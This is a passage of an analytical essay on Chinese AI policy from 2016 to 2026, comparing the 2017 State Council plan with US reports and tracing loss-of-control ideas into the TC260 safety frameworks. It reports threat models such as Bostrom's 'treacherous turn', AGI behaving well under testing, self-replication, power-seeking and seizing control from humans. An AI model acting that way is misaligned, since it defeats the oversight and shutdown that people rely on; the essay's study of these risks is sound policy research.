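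American planning may have been the model for the 2017 plan, and the broader of the two American reports discussed AGI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the government. The report describes an intelligence explosion that could leave people without control of their destiny, or extinct, but concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

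The Council gave two reasons for setting aside fears of an intelligence explosion. It agreed with most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on longer-term ones. A Chinese official who studied this report for guidance would have learned about the intelligence explosion together with these reasons for setting it aside.

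The second report, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), concerns research funding and takes AGI more seriously. A passage headed "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence" describes systems with the flexibility of human intelligence across many domains, which shows that American officials, too, could use "general-purpose" for something close to AGI. It treats AlphaGo as a typical narrow system because using it for anything but Go would take a great deal of re-engineering. A later passage discusses AI that rewrites its own software and recommends research on how to confine such systems during testing, check that they still follow their designers' goals, and teach them what their users value.

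| Topic | White House reports, October 2016 | State Council plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fund research that industry is unlikely to pay for | Build an industry and lead the world by 2030 |
| Force | Recommendations, with no research agenda for individual agencies | Instructions to every province and ministry, with output targets |
| Research | Basic research, human-AI collaboration, robots, better chips | Much the same, with more on swarm, brain-inspired and quantum AI |
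| Jobs | Retraining and inequality | Retraining, with employment as the main near-term concern |
| Law and ethics | Bias, fairness, explanations of decisions | Liability, privacy, ethical codes, new laws by 2025 |
| Policing | Crime and crowd prediction, with concerns about justice | Surveillance, smart courts, early warning of threats to stability |
| Armed forces | Autonomous weapons and humanitarian law | Sharing of research between civilian and military institutions |
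| AGI | Decades away, but worth long-term research | One phrase in a list of research topics |
| Loss of control | Research on confining and monitoring self-improving systems | One mention of "robot alienation" |

In a later report, the Executive Office of the President discussed jobs at greater length and called for aggressive action to help Americans who lost out because of automation.

The seven strategies in the American research plan cover long-term research, human-AI collaboration, ethics, safety, shared data, standards and workforce. Each has a counterpart in the Chinese plan, but almost any government planning for AI would have covered these subjects. Nothing peculiar to the American reports, such as their account of AI's history in three "waves", stands out in the Chinese text. Kania's claim is therefore a plausible explanation of why Beijing wanted a plan, but it is harder to support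 as an explanation of the plan's contents.

On AGI, the comparison suggests that the Chinese drafters did not borrow from the American reports. Those reports, which were free to download, contained a definition of AGI, a summary of expert forecasts, possible signs of its approach, and a short research agenda for keeping it under control. If the Chinese drafters worked from them, they left out nearly all of this material.

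### What the plan says

In 2017, China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* and told provincial governments and ministries to implement it. The plan describes AI as a strategic technology, a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It sets targets in three steps and aims to give China a "first-mover advantage", but says the country lags behind in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

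| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China is the main global centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

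A trillion yuan was worth almost $150 billion at the time. To meet the targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. Growth in related industries would fall from 38 per cent a year in the first period to 15 per cent in the second. The targets are minimums, but they suggest that the drafters expected a successful industry that would slowly mature. Somebody who expected an intelligence explosion before 2030, or who thought that the first country to build AGI would win everything, would have had little reason to set a revenue target.

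The characters 通用人工智能, which form the Chinese term for AGI, occur once in the Chinese text, in a box listing eight research topics. The last item under the first topic, "big data intelligence", is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. This can mean "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". But Chinese has no spaces between words, so 通用 ("general") may instead modify "mathematical models". The item would then call for general mathematical models of AI and would not refer to AGI. DigiChina translates the item as "common AI data models and theories".

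On the most generous reading, the plan named AGI in 2017. The drafters did not define it, set a date for it or give any institution the job of building it. They set a more ambitious goal for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", in which people and machines would work together with what the drafters called a "human in the loop". Its learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. One of their examples was a system to help keep nuclear power stations safe.

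The plan comes closest to warning about loss of control when it calls for international research on 机器人异化, "robot alienation". In Marxist writing, 异化 is what happens when something people have made becomes an alien power over them, which would fairly describe Bostrom's worry. The phrase could also refer to robots that malfunction, or to how robots affect human relationships. The plan does not explain it, and lists it with safety supervision as a problem for all countries. It treats jobs as a near-term risk of AI and social ethics as a long-term one. It calls for AI to remain "safe, reliable and controllable", but the dangers it spells out are unemployment, invasions of privacy and challenges to legal and international norms.

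### Programmes already under way

Most of the 2017 plan's content can be traced to Chinese sources. In March 2015, a year before the Seoul match, Robin Li used his seat on China's national political advisory body to propose a state-backed AI project called "China Brain". In July, the State Council included AI in its guideline for "Internet Plus", a policy of spreading the internet through the rest of the economy. The national five-year plan that the legislature adopted on 16 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, already named AI among the technologies in which China sought breakthroughs.

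In May 2016 four government agencies issued the Internet Plus AI plan, a three-year programme to carry out the 2015 guideline. They wanted public libraries of training data, new computing clusters for very large deep learning and an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan. They also wanted China's technology and industry to be in step with the rest of the world by 2018. The 2017 plan's first target, to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, therefore repeated an existing aim with a later date, but its ambition to lead the world by 2030 was new.

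The plan's research agenda came largely from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice president of the academy, described its "AI 2.0" project in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, published in December 2016. Pan argued that the internet, sensor networks and big data had changed the conditions in which AI develops, and named five directions: big data intelligence, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to its list of major science projects for 2030. In July the same five directions, slightly reordered, became the first five topics in the list of basic theories in the State Council's plan. That November the science ministry set up an advisory committee for the plan, with Pan as its head.

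The Chinese plan and the American reports have no such specific match. Pan and his colleagues followed foreign research, so the ideas in "AI 2.0" were not purely Chinese. But their five directions are a programme for networks, sensors, robots and people working together, not a plan to build one machine with human-level intelligence.

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argued in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the plan gathered programmes that already existed. The plan's text largely supports this. The drafters organized research under the formula "1+N", where "1" was the new AI megaproject and "N" was the AI work in other national programmes, including those on chips, brain science, quantum computing, smart manufacturing and big data. In the section on resources, they promised more public money, but first told officials to make full use of the funds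 and research bases they already had.

Bureaucratic interests help explain why these programmes were gathered together. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and tied AI to nearly every other major science programme. The plan gave the ministry a new office to run. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, compared the result to a list for Santa and thought the drafters had included some phrases only to placate other parts of the bureaucracy. This is a reason not to read much into any single item in a box.

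Chinese companies and scientists were also working on AI before the national plan. Tse and Wang report that more than 40 per cent of the world's top AI papers in 2015 had at least one Chinese author, and that Chinese AI patent applications grew by 186 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Newsweek (2019) puts private investment in Chinese AI at $4.5 billion over the five years to 2017. That total includes money invested before and after AlphaGo, so it cannot show how much difference the matches made. Local governments were also planning AI investments, and Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the national plan appeared.

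### Timing, priority or content

The plan's content shows little influence from AlphaGo. The method that made the program famous, deep reinforcement learning (in which a neural network improves by trial and error), is one of nine entries under the sixth research topic. Pan's five directions come first, and the long lists of smart farms, hospitals, courts and factories continue the work of Internet Plus. The plan does not mention AlphaGo, but this is weak evidence against its influence, because State Council plans seldom discuss the events that prompted them.

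China would probably have produced a national AI plan by 2018 or 2019 even without the AlphaGo match, since the AI 2.0 project was moving through the Chinese government and other countries were publishing strategies. AlphaGo may have brought the plan forward, but so may the American reports. The two effects are hard to separate because the White House announced its own work on AI in May 2016, less than two months after the Seoul match.

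The strongest case for AlphaGo's influence is that it raised AI's priority. Between May 2016 and July 2017, AI went from a three-year programme run by four agencies to a State Council plan that ran to 2030 and aimed for world leadership. Something persuaded senior politicians to care more about AI, and the two professors said it was Lee Sedol's defeat. But the Internet Plus AI plan came out two months after that defeat and still had modest aims, which is a reason for some caution. Most of the work on that plan may have been finished before the match, or the shock may have taken longer to reach senior politicians than the Sputnik comparison suggests.

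## From the first Politburo session on AI to the call for general AI, 2018 to 2023

On 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council issued the 2017 plan, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who sat on the committee advising the government on how to carry out the plan, gave the lecture. The readout appears in English in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). It covers Gao's lecture in one sentence, and nearly all the rest is Xi's remarks.

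### Competition without AGI

Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it would pull other industries along behind it. He described faster development as an important "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He wanted scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and China to have the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Much of the rest of his remarks concerned uses of AI in factories, hospitals, schools, care for the elderly and public security.

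This language is competitive, but it lacks the claims that make up the race idea. Xi was speaking of AI as a whole. He did not describe a threshold that one country would cross first, or a lead that others could never close, and he wanted demand and the market to guide research. Bill Bishop (2018), who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, went further the same day. He thought the Party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, whose winner would gain massive economic, social and military advantages. Xi may well have seen it that way, but a government could hold that view without having heard of AGI.

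China's leaders also had more immediate worries. On the day of the session, the Politburo admitted that the economy was getting worse. Six months earlier, the US government had barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that could not operate without their chips.

Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". The 2017 plan had already used the same three adjectives, so they did not originate in Gao's lecture, and "controllable" (可控) does not necessarily refer to Bostrom's fear of losing control of AI. The word is also half of the technology policy slogan 自主可控. In an editor's note to *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Graham Webster of DigiChina explains that the slogan means freedom from problematic foreign dependence or interference.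 A chip is "controllable" in this sense if the United States cannot cut off its supply.

The readout does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Xi's list of AI's new features, including human-machine cooperation, group intelligence and autonomous operation, closely follows the research directions Pan Yunhe had supplied for the 2017 plan.

Gao's lecture remains unpublished, but another gives some idea of what senior officials could hear about AGI. Tan Tieniu spoke to the legislature's standing committee on 26 October, five days before the Politburo met, according to CCAS's *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*. Tan described human-level intelligence in every area as AI's "grand ultimate goal" and said that the field would inevitably move from specialized to general AI. Most of his evidence was foreign. He cited the American research plan of 2016, the ambitions of DeepMind's co-founder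 Demis Hassabis, and a Microsoft laboratory for general AI involving more than 100 scientists. China's 2017 plan had made almost no use of the American plan's passage on general AI, but a year later Tan presented it to Chinese legislators as a sign of where research was heading.

Tan said that general AI was still in its "starting phase" and that several past slumps in the field had come from unrealistic goals. He did not tell his audience to hurry. He cited a report on malicious uses of AI by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others, but listed the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years as a popular misconception. He came closest to the idea of an AI race when he quoted, without attribution, Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark to Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

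### The paper Gao Wen co-wrote

Gao and six co-authors presented a much darker view in a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. The paper appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which funded the work through a consulting project on AI security and self-reliance.

They traced the danger to three sources. First, people cannot see why a complex model reaches its decisions, so they cannot tell whether something has interfered with its objective. Second, algorithms and hardware fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Third, and closest to Western warnings about AGI, a system that redesigns itself could quickly outgrow human understanding and might stop obeying once it had "autonomous consciousness". Testing would offer little reassurance, since an AGI could adapt its behaviour to its circumstances, and early good conduct would be a poor guide to what it did later.

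Much of this came from Bostrom. The authors cited *Superintelligence* at least five times, including for the "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while weak and betrays people once strong. They also adopted his four ways of giving a machine safe motives. Engineers could write rules or goals into it directly, limit its ambitions, start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure for the machine to work out what is right. The authors saw a problem with the first method, because a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, an example nearly identical to one in Bostrom's book.

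Their notes also cite other Western works, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. They concluded that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, and that humanity should therefore design a controlled one. The many footnotes are direct evidence of the borrowing, so it does not have to be inferred from timing or similar wording.

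Bostrom's argument requires only a capable machine with a goal, but Gao and his co-authors made consciousness central to theirs. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts their paper among the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers but finds it confused, partly because "consciousness" seems to mean an efficient way of learning in one passage and a tendency to evade control in another. Gao and his co-authors also call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then conclude that reproducing those values would be extremely difficult.

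The paper also drew on a Chinese argument. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, one of the country's best-known experts on machine learning, wrote in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that researchers should stay away from strong AI. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), an American organisation concerned with risks to humanity, quote his advice that anybody who really expected such work to succeed "should not touch strong AI". A month later, Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the same magazine that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI. Zhao Tingyang, a prominent philosopher, had meanwhile warned in an essay that superintelligence might bring an irreversible end to humanity. Ding translated the essay into English in *The Bostrom of China?*.

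Huang co-wrote the 2021 paper with Gao and others, and its ideas probably came more from him than from Gao. According to Logogram, he was already writing in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could improve itself, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Gao, by contrast, has published more than 1,000 papers, mostly on subjects like computer vision and video coding.

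ChinaTalk takes the paper as one sign that Xi chooses experts who worry about AI's risks. But the paper came out two and a half years after Gao's lecture, so it cannot have been a reason for choosing him. He may have held the same views in 2018, and may even have mentioned them to the Politburo, but the paper is evidence only that he knew Bostrom's argument by 2021 and endorsed a version of it.

### From "superintelligence" to "increasingly advanced AI"

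By then the warning had appeared in a text with more institutional backing, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. The document, about a page long, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and calls for cooperation across regions and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race".

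Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two of the Academy's institutes were among the endorsers, but the published list of main endorsers includes no ministry. The drafters also wanted foreigners to read the principles. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) described the English edition as an invitation to an open discussion, and said the principles had more substance than the OECD's but lacked concrete steps.

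Three weeks later, a national expert committee on AI governance published its own principles. The committee asked for continued research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI", as DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates the phrase, and for AI always to develop in a direction beneficial to society. The Beijing text's clause on AGI ends with almost the same hope, but the committee did not name AGI in its call for research on future risks. It may have kept the idea and dropped the foreign term, or it may have wanted wording that would cover any future system.

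The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 are more detailed. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* sets out six basic requirements, on welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and ethical education, and 18 more specific ones. None of the six specifically concerns AGI or superintelligence, but the controllability requirement is strong. People must be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. This applies equally to a warehouse robot and to a machine more intelligent than people, so it is better evidence of a general principle than of Bostrom's influence.

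### Counting research on AGI

In 2023 CSET published a study by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and two colleagues that used scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to try to determine what Chinese laboratories were working on.

The team began with a dozen kinds of research that they considered steps towards AGI, such as reasoning, memory, artificial emotion, robot navigation and chips modelled on neurons. They searched Chinese and English databases for each, sorted the results with an expert's help, and searched again under the names of the researchers who wrote the most interesting papers. After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers by scientists at Chinese institutions, with more than 2,000 authors and covering every area. Another 61 entries dealt with AGI in general. The team concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

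The study is good evidence that China had many people with relevant skills, but weaker evidence of what they were trying to build, because an engineer who improves a robot's navigation may only want a better robot. The team had also excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, facial recognition and similar topics, and said that the remainder did not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. There is no matching count for the United States. Any country with a research community this large would probably publish in all twelve areas, whether or not its government cared about AGI.

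CSET probably overstates the share of papers from five Beijing institutions, which it puts at 587 papers, or about 70 per cent of the collection. That figure is the sum of the five separate totals, so a paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua counts twice. Beijing would remain the main centre even with a lower share.

The most disputed claim is about motive. According to the study, the 2017 plan announced China's intent to create AGI and named general AI as a key to world dominance in the field. Heide, writing for the research centre GovAI, says that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems, and that AGI was not an explicit priority before 2023. Heide's account fits the text better. The plan's "first-mover advantage" refers to AI as a whole, and its one possible mention of general AI is ambiguous. The papers could still show scientists working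 towards AGI, but not because the plan ordered it.

### Zhu's other route

Foreign institutions are fairly uncommon in CSET's collection, except for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which authors listed 28 times. They listed every other foreign university fewer than seven times. CSET attributes UCLA's count to Song-Chun Zhu (Zhu Songchun in Chinese order), who ran a centre for computer vision, cognition and robotics there from 2002 to 2020 before returning to lead the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

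Zhu wanted AGI that could work out how to reach a goal from little data, an idea that has little to do with scaling up chatbots. In a 2017 essay in Chinese, he compared AI that needs large amounts of data to a parrot, which can repeat a phrase without knowing what it refers to. His preferred model was a crow that drops nuts on a road for passing cars to crack, and learns to collect them when the traffic lights stop the cars. The crow has a goal, watches how things work and makes a plan, all without millions of labelled examples. BIGAI's simulated child, Tong Tong, is an attempt to build a machine that can do the same.

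This makes Zhu's approach hard to classify as Western or Chinese. He developed it largely in California, but it differs from the one OpenAI made famous, and he had it well before ChatGPT. His institute, BIGAI, also had state support before ChatGPT. Beijing announced the construction of a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Park" near it in November 2021, and in October 2022 BIGAI became host to the country's only national key laboratory for general AI. Because these projects predate ChatGPT, 通用人工智能 cannot have been just a new label for products like ChatGPT in their case.

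In March 2023 Zhu used his membership of the national political advisory body, where Robin Li had proposed a "China Brain", to suggest that China raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" and seize the global high ground in technology and industry. "Two Bombs, One Satellite" was the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. The state gathered its best scientists for it, several of whom had returned from the United States.

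Of the Chinese proposals through 2023 described so far, Zhu's is the closest to the race idea. But he took his model from Chinese history, and he made the proposal 15 months before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness". He also directed an institute that would clearly have benefited. Members of the advisory body submit thousands of proposals every year, and the government is free to ignore them.

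### The April 2023 sentence

Eight weeks later, the Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 in a readout for the first time. Jiang and Feng reported that the 28 April meeting was the leaders' regular quarterly meeting on the economy. It was not a study session, and no AI expert lectured. The meeting came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The readout included an instruction for officials to value the development of general AI (重视通用人工智能发展), create an ecosystem for innovation (营造创新生态) and guard against risks (重视防范风险). It came after instructions about electric cars, charging stations, energy storage and the power grid. Trivium China's *New technologies, same old playbook* (2023) identified the meeting's main subjects as technological self-reliance and the weak recovery from the Covid pandemic.

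Heide read the sentence as the start of a "clear policy shift" towards the kind of technology that DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing. ChinaTalk's Irene also thought it mattered, because it was apparently the first statement attributed to Xi to use the phrase, but pointed out that lower officials had used it earlier. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors had carried an opinion piece on how to assign criminal blame to "AGI robots". In 2022 a district of Hangzhou had published a flattering profile of an entrepreneur who dreamed of changing the world with AGI.

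Both readings can be true, because Heide describes national priorities and Irene describes the history of a phrase. But an opinion piece and a profile are weak support for Irene's conclusion that officials had embraced AGI "wholesale". Of Irene's three earlier examples, only Beijing's innovation park involved substantial funding. Heide has better evidence, because Beijing's government issued detailed measures within weeks. Still, these measures document a shift towards large models, which a government could make after seeing ChatGPT without expecting machines to match people at most tasks.

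Other official remarks from that year had a similar emphasis. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, was clearly excited about AI's effect on productivity. According to CSIS, Wu told a Beijing conference that summer that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", and discussed its effects on labour, production and business models. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* also summarizes remarks in which Wu discussed how AGI would blend with biological, physical and digital systems.

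It is harder to tell which risks the Politburo had in mind. Xi chaired another meeting on 30 May, on national security. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reported that the official statement on that meeting stressed the need to safeguard political security and to improve the governance of internet data and AI. Since the statement put these subjects together, the leaders were probably thinking about chatbots that spread forbidden opinions or leak data. They could also have been worried about loss of control, but neither text mentions it.

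### What the local programmes paid for

Beijing's two documents of 2023, a set of measures to promote general AI and a plan for partnerships with industry, mostly address shortages of computing power and training data. One of them described large-model developers' need for more computing power as "urgent", and American export controls had probably made the shortage worse. The city planned to combine computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, subsidize it, and give Beijing's model developers priority. It also looked for spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. For training data, Heide describes a partnership with nine initial members, a trading platform, and a scheme to crowdsource data labelling online.

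| Date | Programme | What it provided | What "general AI" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Innovation park, Beijing | A site near BIGAI and two leading universities, due for completion in 2024 | Largely BIGAI's approach |
| October 2022 | National key laboratory at BIGAI | National status for the institute's research | Largely BIGAI's approach |
| December 2022 | Peking University institute in Wuhan | A joint venture with the city, with Zhu as chief scientist | BIGAI's approach, with local uses |
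| May 2023 | Beijing's measures | Subsidized computing, data and research | Mainly large models, with some room for other routes |

In the 2023 documents, the city directed most of the money and computing power to large models, but it also promised to support basic research on reasoning and AI agents, and alternative ways of developing general AI. This allowed for Zhu's approach and suggests that the drafters thought of general AI as something beyond the models then on sale, though they did not say how far beyond.

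A more surprising item is the city's call for more research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which Heide notes is a pillar of safety research at some leading AI companies. The phrase is certainly borrowed from the West, and researchers who fear losing control of AI use it for the problem of making a machine try to do what people want. But OpenAI had also described its work on making chatbots follow instructions as aligning them with users' intent, and a city that hoped to sell chatbots would want that research for commercial reasons.

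The measures were firmer about public opinion. Models with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力), meaning they could influence opinion on a large scale, would have to pass a security assessment by regulators.

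## Loss of control in Chinese safety rules and in Xi's 2025 remarks

In May 2023, the month Beijing issued its measures for general AI, several leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them was Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing principles. Within 16 months, a committee under China's internet regulator published its own description of machines trying to take control from people.

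### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

In November 2023, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the most serious risks of advanced AI and invited China despite considerable controversy. China signed the declaration along with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

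The declaration committed China to very little. The summit may have had more effect on Chinese scholars, because Britain and the United States used it to announce AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and finds that the announcement made a few well-connected Chinese experts want an institute of their own.

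Two of those experts, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, also met Western scientists in a private forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in England in October 2023. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Xue, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.

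The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They proposed five "red lines" for AI: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* describes the red line on power-seeking as a ban on actions by an AI that "unduly increase its power and influence". According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, Chinese officials attended the meeting, which the report interpreted as tacit approval.

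Yao was just as blunt in China. At a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that if nobody did anything, "we are going to be eliminated".

Later that month, the Party's leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which Singer and colleagues consider the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety by then. The Chinese word is again 安全, so its meaning depends on context. The drafters placed the goal among public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which would fit a concern about catastrophe. But the official explanation of the decision mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province came closer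 to Yao's concerns in a *People's Daily* article that called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

An official explanation is more authoritative than a provincial official's article, so the Third Plenum probably did not adopt the warning about loss of control. The plenum did give people who wanted to work on the problem a statement from the leadership to quote.

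### The scenario in the safety frameworks

On 9 September 2024, the standards committee TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The official English text, reproduced by SESEC, warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", copying itself, becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that this was the first time China had included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework.

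The Chinese original is more cautious than the official English version. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the Chinese as saying the scenario "is not ruled out", while the official English reads "there is a risk".

The drafters did little with the scenario in 2024. They put it last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. In a closing table that matches risks with technical countermeasures, the only one they listed for it was emergency management and control for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields. Such measures might shut down a faulty system in a hospital, but would do little against a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. The drafters also asked developers to test their models regularly, but did not mention tests for self-replication or power-seeking.

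The second version came out on 15 September 2025.

| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the scenario off | "Fast development" of AI | A sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence |
| What the AI might do | Gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | The same |
| General principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
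| Human authority | Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control | People should keep the final decision at critical stages |
| Emergency measures | Management and control in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |

Two Chinese experts read the new principle as a warning about human survival. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, on "runaway" risks to humanity's survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in similar terms on the regulator's website. Their commentaries carry less authority than the framework, but the regulator was evidently content for readers to understand it this way.

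Besides runaway machines, the 2025 text warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI. Li Qiang recorded this broader sense of 失控 in the Tsinghua glossary.

### Which features look borrowed

The most telling feature of the scenario is that the AI seeks power (in the Chinese text, 权力, which means authority rather than electricity). An engineer listing the ways software can fail would think of errors, leaks and sabotage, which all appear elsewhere in the 2024 framework, but probably not of a machine that wants power. The idea that a machine might want power as a means to some other goal comes from Bostrom and a few other Western writers.

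Chinese researchers were already working with the concept. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) describes Chinese work on testing language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Both appeared in the framework's scenario four months later.

Self-replication alone is less distinctive, since computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. But replication and power-seeking were the first two red lines in the Beijing statement, which Yao, Xue and Fu had signed six months earlier. The drafters combined them with gathering resources, another part of Bostrom's argument. All three matches are unlikely to appear in one sentence by chance.

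The drafters' mention of self-awareness suggests that the scenario reached them less directly. None of the five red lines concerns consciousness, but Gao Wen and his co-authors had made it central to their version of Bostrom's argument in 2021. The drafters may have taken the scenario from Chinese scientists who had already adapted it, or they may have added self-awareness because most people expect it of a rebellious machine.

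The "leap" that the drafters added in 2025 loosely resembles Good's intelligence explosion. Good thought the explosion would come from machines designing better machines, but the sentence about the leap gives no mechanism. The drafters also had a more recent example of rapid progress. In their preface, they called the past year's breakthroughs in reasoning models and cheap open models "beyond expectation", and they used the same phrase for the imagined leap. After DeepSeek's success, a Chinese committee could have thought of a sudden jump in AI's abilities without drawing on Good's idea.

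Other Chinese institutions acknowledged learning from abroad. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in the preface to a December 2024 report on AI risk that it had drawn widely on international initiatives and the experience of other economies. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a May 2026 essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, that cites the International AI Safety Report and warns about loss of control. The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led that report, but Zeng Yi and other Chinese scientists advised on it, so it is not purely Western.

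The 2024 framework contains no such acknowledgement, so the only evidence of borrowing is its wording. That wording is enough to conclude that the drafters adopted the warning about loss of control in roughly its Western sense, probably through Chinese scientists.

### From frameworks to rules for AI agents

Neither framework is binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that both still matter because Chinese regulators tend to turn such guidance into standards and rules quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

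Sheehan and Singer also consider whether China produced the frameworks for show, and conclude that the main audience was Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the first was meant to carry out a diplomatic initiative that Xi had launched. But the regulator released the second during a national cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. Even so, the standards that had taken effect by then concerned labels on AI-generated content, and control of political content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

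Companies have also made voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later published a domestic version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues treat this as a case of an international idea gaining acceptance in China. The sequence of events supports that interpretation, but it does not show that any of the companies has held back a model.

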